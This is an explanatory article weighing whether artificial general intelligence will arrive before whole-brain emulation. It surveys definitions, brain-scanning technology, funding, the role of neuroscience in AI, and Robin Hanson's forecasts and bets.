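# Will artificial general intelligence arrive before whole-brain emulation?

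## What is being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do, at least as well as they do it. A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and their interactions closely enough to behave as that brain does. The brain can be a particular individual's or one typical of its species. Either technology would put human-level intelligence into a machine. AI developers write and train software and judge it by what it can do, whether or not it works the way a brain does, while emulation researchers scan an actual brain in fine detail and try to make the scan run on a computer. Brain-inspired AI, which borrows principles from neuroscience without copying any brain, counts as AI rather than emulation.

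People often use "uploading" loosely for all brain emulation. Strictly, it means emulating one individual's brain with memories and personality intact. A working model of a typical human brain would be an emulation but not an upload, because it would not reproduce a particular person.

Systematic comparison of the two routes goes back to a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in May 2007 and the roadmap that came out of it, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). The roadmap splits the project into the technologies it would need, partly so that forecasters could estimate when emulation might become possible and whether AI might overtake it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far off success was.

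### Emulation, simulation and language models

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one computer run programs written for another by reproducing the other machine's low-level workings. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the idea to brains. They distinguish emulation, which mimics the internal causes of a system's outward results at some suitable level of detail, from simulation, which mimics the results themselves.

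They also give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state $x(t)$ at time $t$, takes inputs $I$ and produces outputs $O$. Two rules then describe it:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

The rule $f$ moves the state forward one step, and $g$ turns the state into behaviour. A model of the system has its own state $X$ and its own rule $F$. The model simulates the system if, from a matching starting state and with the same inputs, its outputs agree with the original's to within some tolerance. It emulates the system only if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$ when each state of the model is paired with a state of the original. Two models could therefore give the same answers to every question even though only one of them is an emulation.

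Taken strictly, this definition is too demanding for brains. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until two copies behave differently, and as few as three neurons can be chaotic, so no model will track a person's every future thought. But brains work despite being noisy, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such an emulation would do something the original might well have done, though not exactly what the original went on to do.

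A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, differs from a brain emulation. Developers train it on text to predict what comes next. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) imagine a language model trained on one person's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Under the report's definitions, the diary model is a simulation. This doesn't count against language models as a route to AGI, because most definitions of AGI concern only what a system can do, not how it does it.

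Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. They would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change state. These include the rules for learning, which describe how neurons and synapses change with experience over minutes to years. How detailed the database and rules must be is an open question, and much of the disagreement about whether emulation is feasible is about this.

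### Neurons, synapses and the sizes of brains

A neuron is a cell that carries signals, mostly electrical ones, and passes them on to other cells, mainly at synapses. A synapse is a junction where one neuron releases a chemical that the next one detects. The connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which others. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the animal's brain. This convention is useful because other writers use the phrase inconsistently.

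Four animals come up again and again in this field.

| Animal | Neurons | Increase over the animal above |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | roughly 470 times |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 500 times |
| Human | about 86 billion | roughly 1,200 times |

The worm figure covers its whole body, and about half of those neurons are in the head. The worm has about 10,000 synapses. The fly figure is close to an actual count. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 139,255 neurons and the 54.5 million synapses between them from the brain of one female fly. Zanichelli and colleagues give 63 to 70 million neurons for the adult mouse, whose brain has about one three-thousandth the volume of a human's.

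The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is quite uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a 2009 study of four men's brains. A sample that small can only place the average for such men between about 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap. The uncertainty hardly matters here, because an error of twenty or thirty billion neurons changes the size of the job by less than a factor of two, while the step up from the mouse is a factor of more than a thousand.

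### Three abilities, and two ways to read a brain

Zanichelli and colleagues say that emulating a brain requires recording its activity, mapping its wiring, and building a working model from both. Researchers record activity in a living animal, using electrodes or fluorescent markers viewed through a microscope. They use the recordings to help set the model's parameters, such as how strongly a neuron responds to its inputs, and later to test whether the model behaves correctly. Mapping happens after death, in preserved tissue. The model is built on a computer, ideally with a simulated body to move and simulated surroundings to sense.

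The 2008 roadmap divided the work differently, into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. It did not list recording from the same brain while it was alive as a separate item. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers could deduce what a neuron or synapse does from how it looks, but they listed this among their main uncertainties, and it remains one. A preserved brain may be enough if structure reveals function. Otherwise, researchers have to measure function in living tissue, which in large brains is far harder than mapping.

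"Neuron-level scanning" can mean any imaging or recording that distinguishes individual neurons, which the usual hospital brain scans do not. Emulation requires more than that. An image that separates every neuron but misses the synapses doesn't provide a wiring diagram, and a recording of every neuron's activity doesn't directly show which cells connect to which.

Destructive scanning records a brain's structure from preserved tissue and destroys the brain in the process. Technicians typically cut the tissue into very thin slices and image them under a microscope. The slices may be only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), but the method uses microscopes, blades and software, not nanotechnology in the sense of tiny machines. Sandberg and Bostrom built their roadmap around this approach because it had already worked on a small scale.

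Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who took part in the Oxford workshop, pointed out that nanomedical devices inside the body might scan a living brain without destroying it. Researchers can now record from only about a million neurons in a mouse at once, roughly 1% of its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable technology that would record all of a mouse's neurons at useful speed, "barring, speculatively, neural dust", a proposal for tiny implanted sensors. So the common claim that brain emulation has to wait for nanotechnology clearly holds for scanning a living brain, but it does not follow for destructive scanning.

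### What "first" could mean

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked the possible achievements. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan and a brain database, none of which is an emulation. Next is a model that shows generic brain activity, such as the patterns of deep sleep or wakefulness. A species-generic emulation ranks above that. It shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn, but it doesn't reproduce any particular person. An individual emulation, the next level, resembles one person's brain more than anyone else's and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. The three highest criteria are filling a social role (such as doing every task in some ordinary human job), being conscious, and being the same person as the original. They left these three largely unexamined because they considered them too poorly understood or too hard to test.

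Someone hoping to outlive their body wants at least an individual emulation. An employer wants one that can do the job, and wouldn't much care whose brain it came from. A generic emulation might be of little immediate use to either, since it would presumably have to learn a trade as a person does. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate measurement, so a model can have every component needed to count as an emulation and still be a poor copy.

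Speed and cost also matter. An emulation can count as successful even if it runs slower than the original, but at a thousandth of natural speed it would take about eleven months to do an eight-hour day's work. Such an emulation would be a historic demonstration but would have almost no economic value. For this reason, Sandberg and Bostrom asked when the resources would exist to produce an emulation at a given level of detail for a given price. They were interested in the first success, which might need far more computing power than later versions.

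AGI has the opposite difficulty, since plenty of systems exist to be judged but there is no agreement on the test. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, as 吴 recounts in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Google DeepMind's researchers prefer a scale. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that their "competent" AGI matches the median skilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks, their "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and the top grade outperforms everyone. The AI researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills and gives no credit for skills as such.

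AGI is already here by the looser standards. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued on such grounds in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, reach the same conclusion using a higher standard. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they argue that AGI need not be perfect, master every field or resemble a human mind, because no person is perfect or masters everything.

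When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Huang had made a similar claim in March, using a definition that his interviewer supplied and that Fortune (2026) called "very unusual". A month after Astra's release, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, still put AGI in the future, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In November, Ethan Mollick wrote about a newer model in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. His answer to whether AGI had arrived was "almost", even after he limited the question to intellectual tasks that people do on a computer.

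A fair amount of this dispute is about words, judging by Aguilera Briones (2026). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against several families of definition. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's scale, the psychological tests and Chollet's skill-learning measure, and could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence of AI actually replacing workers. One author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of which is now out of date. On ARC-AGI-3, a later test in Chollet's series, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, but the test's organisers warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

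There is no such dispute about human brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues found that work on mice and humans was still at the proof-of-concept stage, so loosening the definition of emulation doesn't mean that one already exists, as it can with AGI. If AGI means the broad but uneven competence of early language models, it has already come first. The order is uncertain only under a stricter definition of AGI. The stricter that definition is, the more time emulation has to arrive first, especially if one slow run of a generic human brain counts as success. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is between software that can do nearly all cognitive work and an emulation that can do a human job at a useful speed and a price somebody would pay.

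## The case that AI comes first

People who expect AI to arrive before emulation give two main reasons. Some think engineers can build AGI without learning much about the brain. Others think knowledge of the brain will matter a great deal, but that AI developers will find a use for it long before anyone has enough of it to run an emulation. These views disagree about how much AI depends on neuroscience, but they reinforce each other. Unless progress on emulation speeds up greatly, emulation can come first only if ordinary AI engineering stalls short of AGI and new findings in neuroscience do little to restart it.

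### Building intelligence without copying it

AI developers can use any method that works. If a simple method does a task as well as the brain's own method, they can use it without finding out how the neurons do it. But emulation researchers have to reproduce every detail that affects behaviour, including details that exist only because brains are made of living cells. Slow chemical signals and the size of the skull limited how brains could evolve. Much of the brain also does jobs such as keeping the body upright, which a program doesn't need to do to draft a contract.

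In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, described an extreme version of this, a mathematical, "top-down" approach that works from first principles and makes little or no use of biology. Developers instead train today's leading systems on enormous amounts of data, and often can't explain how those systems do what they do. But this training uses about as little biological detail as the mathematical approach would have.

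AGI could need far less computing power than whole-brain emulation. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence in 2020, thought that about $10^{15}$ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. Zanichelli and colleagues analysed two models of a human brain, and the more biologically realistic one would need about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second to run at natural speed. That is 14,000 times as many, and the model leaves out long-term learning. Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain, but it would have to be thousands of times too low for AGI to need as much computing power as this model.

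Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, lists the technologies each approach depends on. For AI built from scratch, he lists computing hardware and AI research, which speed each other up because faster chips let researchers test more algorithms and better algorithms help engineers design chips. He thinks the two together would be enough, but this is nearly true by definition, because he counts as AI research only work that leads towards AGI. The absence of biology from the list is more informative. For emulation, he lists hardware, neuroscience and nanoscale neural probes, which are proposed devices small enough for very large numbers of them to record from inside a living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation could work without the probes, but their plan still requires a full scan of a brain and a great many laboratory experiments on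 neurons.

### Software experiments and tissue experiments

An AI developer with a new idea can try it on a small model in hours or days, run many variations at once and copy whatever works at almost no cost. Brain tissue is much slower to work with. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. Even the complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system came out of a decade-long partnership, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*.

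Experiments on living neurons are also slow. A neuron grown in a dish to study how it changes with experience needs one to three months to mature before the experiment can start. Destructive scanning can't be repeated on the same brain, so a team that later discovers it should have stained for some other molecule has to begin again with another brain.

This contrast can be overstated, since the largest AI training runs also take months and a laboratory can shorten a scan by buying more microscopes. The bigger difference may be that AI developers can predict some aspects of a large model's performance from a series of smaller models, whereas nobody knows how much of a method that works on a fly will carry over to a human brain.

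Emulation also depends on AI, while AI doesn't depend on emulation in the same way. In the Wellcome estimate, imaging the mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, but paying people to correct the software's tracing errors would cost another $7–21 billion. Better tracing software is the obvious way to reduce that second cost, so emulation gets cheaper as AI improves. Emulation doesn't necessarily have to wait for AGI, since tracing neurons is a narrow skill, but it is harder to imagine emulation advancing quickly without progress in AI.

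### Money and staff

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation. Funding is just as skewed toward AI, though all the figures are rough.

| Field | Approximate spending per year |
|---|---|
| Brain emulation specifically | tens of millions of dollars |
| Basic research on how brains compute | $1–4 billion |
| All neuroscience, most of it on disease | $30 billion |
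| AI research and development | $100–200 billion |

AI research and development gets thousands of times as much money as emulation, and total spending on AI, including data centres, is hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Comparing AI with emulation alone exaggerates the gap, because emulation researchers can use discoveries from the rest of neuroscience. It is unclear how much this adds, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that basic neuroscience gets only about $0.5 billion a year. But even if every neuroscientist in the world worked on emulation, AI would still have at least three times the budget.

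One reason for the imbalance is that companies can sell AI that falls well short of AGI. Such a model can still write code and answer customers' questions, and the revenue helps pay for the next one. A partial emulation is a scientific dataset, which a university or charity might fund but hardly anyone would buy.

Plenty of governments and a few individuals could give emulation research a billion dollars, which is ten to fifty times what it now gets in a year. That would buy microscopes and staff, but it wouldn't make neurons mature faster or remove the need to succeed with a mouse before attempting a human brain. The funding gap is therefore good evidence about the next several years, but weaker evidence about a future in which AI progress has stopped for decades and investors are looking for something else.

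Prominent AI researchers have shown little interest in emulation. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the 100 most-cited AI authors who replied chose emulation, while 46% of respondents from AGI conferences did, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online study guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The most-cited authors were not neutral, because they had built their careers on other methods, but they were right about where the next decade's progress would come from.

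### AI from partial knowledge of the brain

Engineering could still stall, because current methods may lack something that brains have. People learn to speak from far less language than today's models train on, and the brain runs on very little power. If something is missing, researchers would naturally look for it in the brain. Eth allows for this by adding brain-inspired AI to the scheme as a separate route.

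| Route | What developers take from the brain | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI built from scratch ("de novo") | Nothing, necessarily | Hardware and AI research |
| Brain-inspired AI ("neuromorphic") | Some key features of its architecture | Hardware and a conceptual understanding of how the brain works |
| Whole-brain emulation | A model of one person's brain | More hardware, detailed neuroscience and, in Eth's view, nanoscale probes |

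Eth reserves "emulation" for copies of particular people, so he places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between emulation and brain-inspired AI.

Brain-inspired AI requires less detail about the brain than emulation does, because its developers can fill gaps in the biology with other methods. Suppose neuroscientists worked out roughly how the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, stores an event after a single exposure. An engineer could write a program that did the same job in a different way, and use ordinary machine learning for whatever the biologists hadn't explained. An emulation researcher would still need the actual connections in somebody's hippocampus, their strengths, and accurate rules for how they change.

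*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difference using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation: what problem the brain is solving, what algorithm it uses, and how its cells carry out that algorithm. Brain-inspired AI can stop at the algorithm, whereas emulation has to include the cells. The paper says that detailed simulation at the cellular level is probably many years away and would use computers very inefficiently. Several of the other projects it reviews require much less. For example, researchers could train a model to imitate an animal's visual system, adjust an existing AI system using recordings of brain activity, or try to infer what goals the brain's learning serves. The paper is about making AI safer and favors projects that wouldn't make it much more capable, but each of these is still a way to put partial knowledge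 of the brain into software without emulation.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought it fairly likely that AI would be "first to cross the finishing line" even if emulation advanced swiftly, because developers could build brain-inspired AI from partial emulations. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes, includes the passage. A later chapter, which *Superintelligence 27* summarises, treats the two technologies as coupled, so people who set out to build an emulation may end up with brain-inspired AI instead.

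Bostrom's argument assumes that emulation research will produce usable principles before it produces a working copy. But in their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom supposed that people can emulate a brain without understanding it. If so, they might finish a brain map that teaches AI developers very little. In one small example, scientists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for nearly four decades, and it has had little influence on mainstream AI. Eth's scheme also allows for this. He thinks brain-inspired AI requires more conceptual understanding than emulation does and emulation requires more detail, so neither is simply a stage on the way to the other.

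Researchers would probably learn something about how the brain works while learning to copy it. They would have to build models of single neurons and small circuits and check them against real ones before trusting a model of the whole brain. They would therefore be able to copy pieces of a brain some time before they could copy all of it. It is uncertain whether those pieces would be useful to AI developers.

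In 2011, the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, held a two-day workshop on the question. Participants concluded that pushing emulation technology would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, though they acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had collected opinions. In an online discussion of their report, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, one reader couldn't see why brain-inspired AI should come before emulation. The reader argued that good models of neurons leave you about as far from brain-inspired AI as transistors leave you from ordinary AI. Another replied that neurons, unlike transistors, are already good material for building intelligence, and that the brain provides an example of how to put them together. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so researchers will probably simulate those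 parts first.

At the Future of Humanity Institute, which had published the roadmap, those who knew the most neurobiology generally thought it would be hard to get AI from a partial emulation, while those who knew the least thought it would be easiest. This counts somewhat against Bostrom's prediction, and so do two of Eth's views. He expects brain-inspired AI and emulation to arrive fairly close together because they share so many requirements, and he thinks faster progress on neural probes could let emulation arrive first.

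Investors have begun to bet on brain-inspired AI. In June 2026 the start-up Flourish raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). That is many times the annual funding for emulation. Flourish hopes to find the brain's core algorithm and use it to build models that need much less power. The company estimates that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain. The research could take five to ten years, according to Pulse 2.0's *Flourish*. If AGI arrives sooner, as many forecasters now expect, the results will come too late to affect which technology is first.

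### What neuroscience has contributed so far

Bostrom's prediction is easier to believe if neuroscience has a good record of improving AI. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* traces the new wave of AI to discoveries about how animals and people learn and about the brain circuits involved. The article contrasts programs that learn by trial and error, such as those that taught themselves to play Atari games, with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

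Neuroscience directly inspired perhaps two of twenty well-known advances behind modern AI. These were the artificial neural network, in 1958, and the convolutional network, in 1989, which recognises images using layers of filters loosely modelled on the visual system. Another five have some connection with the brain, but engineers or mathematicians might well have found them anyway. Neuroscience seems to have contributed nothing important to the other thirteen, which include backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's connections during training, and the transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models are based.

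Even trial-and-error learning is a doubtful example of AI borrowing from neuroscience. In 1988 Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning, in which a program improves its predictions by comparing each one with the next. He drew on behavioural psychology and the mathematics of making decisions in sequence. Evidence that dopamine neurons in the brain behave in much the same way came in 1997, so in this case neuroscientists learned from AI.

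This tally is crude, because it counts the neural network as one advance among twenty when most of the others depend on it, and because reasonable people could sort some items differently. The trend is harder to dispute, since both clear cases of borrowing date from before 1990.

### Does emulation research speed up AI?

The record may also be thin because neuroscientists don't yet understand enough of the brain to have much to offer. Some people who worry about AI therefore think successful emulation research would be harmful. The announcement of Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) mentions earlier concerns that such research might advance AGI without making it safer, and notes that no consensus emerged.

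The argument is that some features of the brain are much easier to measure and model than others, so researchers could probably emulate parts of the brain long before they could emulate a whole one. In the meantime, AI companies would be best placed to use the researchers' findings, because it's easier to get some useful ability out of a partial model than to make the model faithful to a human being. Emulation researchers might even build such AI themselves. If they couldn't measure how some part of the brain works, they would be tempted to train a neural network to do its job, and the resulting hybrid would be more capable but less like a person. They would also find it hard to keep their findings secret, because a project this large would need many people for many years, and some of them would move to other jobs.

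A rough calculation from 2026 suggests that the effect would be tiny: $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. Suppose AGI is $T$ years away and neuroscience is responsible for a fraction $f$ of AI progress, which makes its contribution worth about $fT$ years. If the world spends $N$ dollars a year on the relevant neuroscience, an investment of $I$ dollars is a share $I/(NT)$ of all the spending before AGI. Multiplying the two gives the time saved:

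$$fT \times \frac{I}{NT} = \frac{fI}{N}$$

The date of AGI cancels out because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but also makes the $100 million a smaller part of the total. With $f$ at 3% and $N$ at $1.5 billion, the answer is 0.002 years, or about three-quarters of a day. Other plausible inputs give anything from a few hours to four days.

The 3% figure is a judgement. Neuroscience might deserve 20% of the credit for AI progress since the 1950s, but more like 5% for the past fifteen years and almost none for the past five. A sudden breakthrough could matter more. If each decade had a 20% chance of a neuroscience discovery that brought AI forward by five years, neuroscience would save an average of one year per decade, which makes $f$ 10%.

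Both sides could be right, because a small average effect can include a small chance of a large one. A one-in-two-thousand chance of bringing AGI forward by five years also averages out at about a day. People who worry about emulation research are mostly thinking of the rare case in which it succeeds, and the calculation doesn't make that case less serious. It does suggest that a funder with $100 million shouldn't expect to change the date of AGI much.

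The calculation also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience. That probably depends on the kind of emulation research. A wiring diagram is of little direct use to AI developers, but the rules by which neurons learn could help them a great deal. A cautious funder might therefore fund brain maps and not research on learning rules. But an emulation without those rules couldn't form lasting memories or learn new skills, so anyone who wanted an emulation that could keep a job would eventually have to work them out.

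## The case that brain emulation comes first

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known defender of the view that emulation will arrive before AGI. He spent nine years in AI research, at Lockheed and NASA, before changing fields, and his 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by cheap brain emulations, or "ems". He expected emulation within roughly a century and thought AI built by the usual methods would take several centuries, so emulation could arrive much later than he expected and still come first.

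### Copying software without understanding it

Hanson compares the brain to an old program that somebody wants to run on a new computer. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that a programmer could watch what the old program does, guess how it works and write something similar, or could write an emulator and run the old program unchanged, without finding out how it works.

Emulating a brain would take cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. Like Sandberg and Bostrom, Hanson assumes that nobody would need to understand how the cells together produce a mind. He told Horgan that none of the three technologies was good enough yet, but all of them probably would be within about a century.

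Part of the appeal is that forecasters can measure these technologies and extend the trends. The clearest trend is in computing, where the price of a given amount of computation fell tenfold about every eight years in the decades before Hanson made his forecast. Microscopes have also become faster. Progress in cell models is much harder to measure, because neuroscientists haven't agreed on how to measure whether a model is accurate enough for a brain built from it to work.

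Hanson also made an economic argument when explaining a bet on the question. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have accumulated many small adjustments to their surroundings, and the more of these a system has, the less sense it makes to redesign it from scratch. The human mind is one of the most intricately adapted systems, and the world economy has adapted to human minds. Hanson therefore expects emulations, which inherit these adaptations, to have a strong advantage over machines whose designers must reinvent them.

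AI developers have since found another way to inherit much of it, by training models on what people have written. A language model picks up a great deal of human knowledge and many human habits from this text without copying anyone's neural wiring. Hanson was comparing emulation with hand-written algorithms, so his argument is weaker against software that learns from billions of pages of human work.

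### How Hanson got centuries

Hanson based his estimate for AI on researchers' judgments of progress in their own fields. In 2012 he returned to a conference in his old specialty, the use of probability in AI, and guessed that in twenty years the field had covered 5–10% of the distance from where it started to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. Several other veterans at the conference roughly agreed, according to *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson, 2012). He kept asking experts he met the same question until 2017. He asked them to judge their subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because otherwise they might redefine it around whatever had since worked.

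The arithmetic is simple. If a subfield covers a fraction $f$ of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same speed, the whole journey takes $20/f$ years. The time remaining is

$$\frac{20}{f} - 20.$$

An answer of 10% means another 180 years, and 5% means another 380. The table applies the formula to some of the answers in the *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, later updated), published by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts.

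| Subfield | Expert | Distance covered in 20 years | Years still to go at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings | Already past human level | 0 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |
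| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt | Less than 0.5% | More than 3,980 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) gives a median wait of 372 years from 2020, which is exactly what an answer of 5% in 2012 implies after subtracting the eight years to 2020. Hanson thought the wait would be even longer, because only half the subfields would have reached human level by the median date, and he expected a broadly capable AI to need most of them.

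About fifteen experts answered, all people Hanson happened to meet. In a 2016 survey, 107 machine-learning researchers gave usable answers to much the same question, and the same arithmetic gave a median of only 36 years from 2020. Experience explains part of the gap. Answers from the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 24. The more experienced respondents may have had better judgement, or they may have been averaging in slow early decades. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents thought progress was speeding up, as did four of the nine people who answered Hanson on that point.

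Surveys that asked for a date were far more optimistic than Hanson's, putting human-level AI thirty or forty years away. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) wondered how both sets of answers could be right. She suggested, among other explanations, that Hanson's small sample might have over-represented slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress.

Assuming a steady pace has a more basic problem. AI researchers made their 5% of progress during two decades in which the computing power available to them grew about a thousandfold. Continuing at the same rate for another 372 years would mean centuries more of that growth. If computing kept getting cheaper at its past rate, and spending on AI rose with the world economy, the largest training run at the end of that period would use about $10^{76}$ operations. On Carlsmith's estimate, a human brain performs about $10^{24}$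 operations in its first thirty years. AI is very unlikely to need $10^{52}$ times as many, and physics would not allow computing to improve for nearly that long.

It is more likely that researchers underestimate how far they have come because their progress compounds. An investment of $1 growing at 10% a year takes about 217 years to reach $1 billion and only 24 more to reach $10 billion. After two centuries, the investor would have less than 2% of the $10 billion and could easily conclude that the goal was thousands of years away.

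Hanson could reply that AI is held back by missing ideas, which more computing power won't supply. But he has suggested that better algorithms come largely from better hardware, because it lets researchers test ideas that used to need too much computing power. He also judged emulation by trends in what it needs, but AI by how far its researchers felt they had come. Neuroscientists might have given him equally discouraging answers about emulation.

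### What the 2020s should have looked like

Language processing would now be about a third of the way from its 1993 starting point to human level at the speed Cardie reported, and would reach it in 2093. Analogical reasoning would have covered less than a tenth of the distance at Mitchell's rate. At these rates, the 2020s should have brought better demonstrations and some useful products, but nothing that competed with people across a wide range of intellectual work.

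AI in late 2026 is far ahead of that. It solves difficult mathematical problems, writes sophisticated code and carries out tasks with many steps, using tools and making decisions along the way. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis still thinks today's models fall short because they don't keep learning from experience as people do, lose track of information over long tasks and make elementary mistakes in reasoning. But in December 2025 he thought AGI might be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he had cut that to two or three. He runs an AI company and admits that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments pay attention, which is reason to discount his dates somewhat. Even an error of several decades, though, would be much smaller than the error in Hanson's survey.

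Hanson distrusts impressive AI demonstrations. In 1983 he read about some, concluded that human-level machines must be close, and left graduate school in physics for Silicon Valley. He says that similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. He prefers to track the share of the world's income that goes to AI rather than to human workers or ordinary machines and computers. That share was still very low and rising very slowly when he answered a magazine's questions after the release of GPT-3, an early large language model.

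In his answers in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson gave about 2150 as his median date for human-level AI of any kind and said he was "pretty sure" it wouldn't come in the next thirty years. But he called emulation only "a bit more likely" to get there first than AI based on language models. He had become much less confident in emulation since 2016, when he thought it would come first even if it took many centuries. As of 2024 he still expected emulations before any other cheap AGI, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*.

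Income is a sensible test, because customers don't keep paying for something that only works as a demonstration. Hanson bet that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, but by October 2024 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave him a 1% chance of winning.

### Two bets on the order

Hanson has also bet the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett that ems will come before AGI built from scratch. Barnett put the bet to the Metaculus community in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In October 2024, 71 forecasters together gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

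Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, so for now the outcome of the bet depends on how AGI is defined. Hanson has already lost by Brockman's standard, but the bet is still open under a stricter one. AGI that borrowed heavily from neuroscience would raise a different dispute, because it would be neither an emulation nor built entirely from scratch.

Hanson's earlier bet with Joshua Fox deals with this more carefully. It falls due when machines of at least human-level general intelligence routinely control more computing power than biological humans do, with human brains counted as computers. Hanson wins if emulations control more of the machines' share than other AGI does, and Fox wins if they control less. The bet is at even odds, and the loser pays whatever $3,000 invested in a stock index fund has grown to by then. For doubtful cases, they agreed to ask whether the technology is closer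 to a copy of the cell connections in a particular brain or to the general algorithms in AI journals. Today's language models are plainly closer to the algorithms.

Fox's bet is about which technology dominates, so Hanson could win even if AGI arrived first, as long as emulations overtook it in time. Measuring by computing power also helps Hanson. If an emulation needs thousands of times as much computing as an AGI that does the same work, a few emulations would count for as much as thousands of AGI workers. But those emulations would also be very expensive to employ, which is a reason to doubt that anyone would run many.

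### Emulation as a hedge

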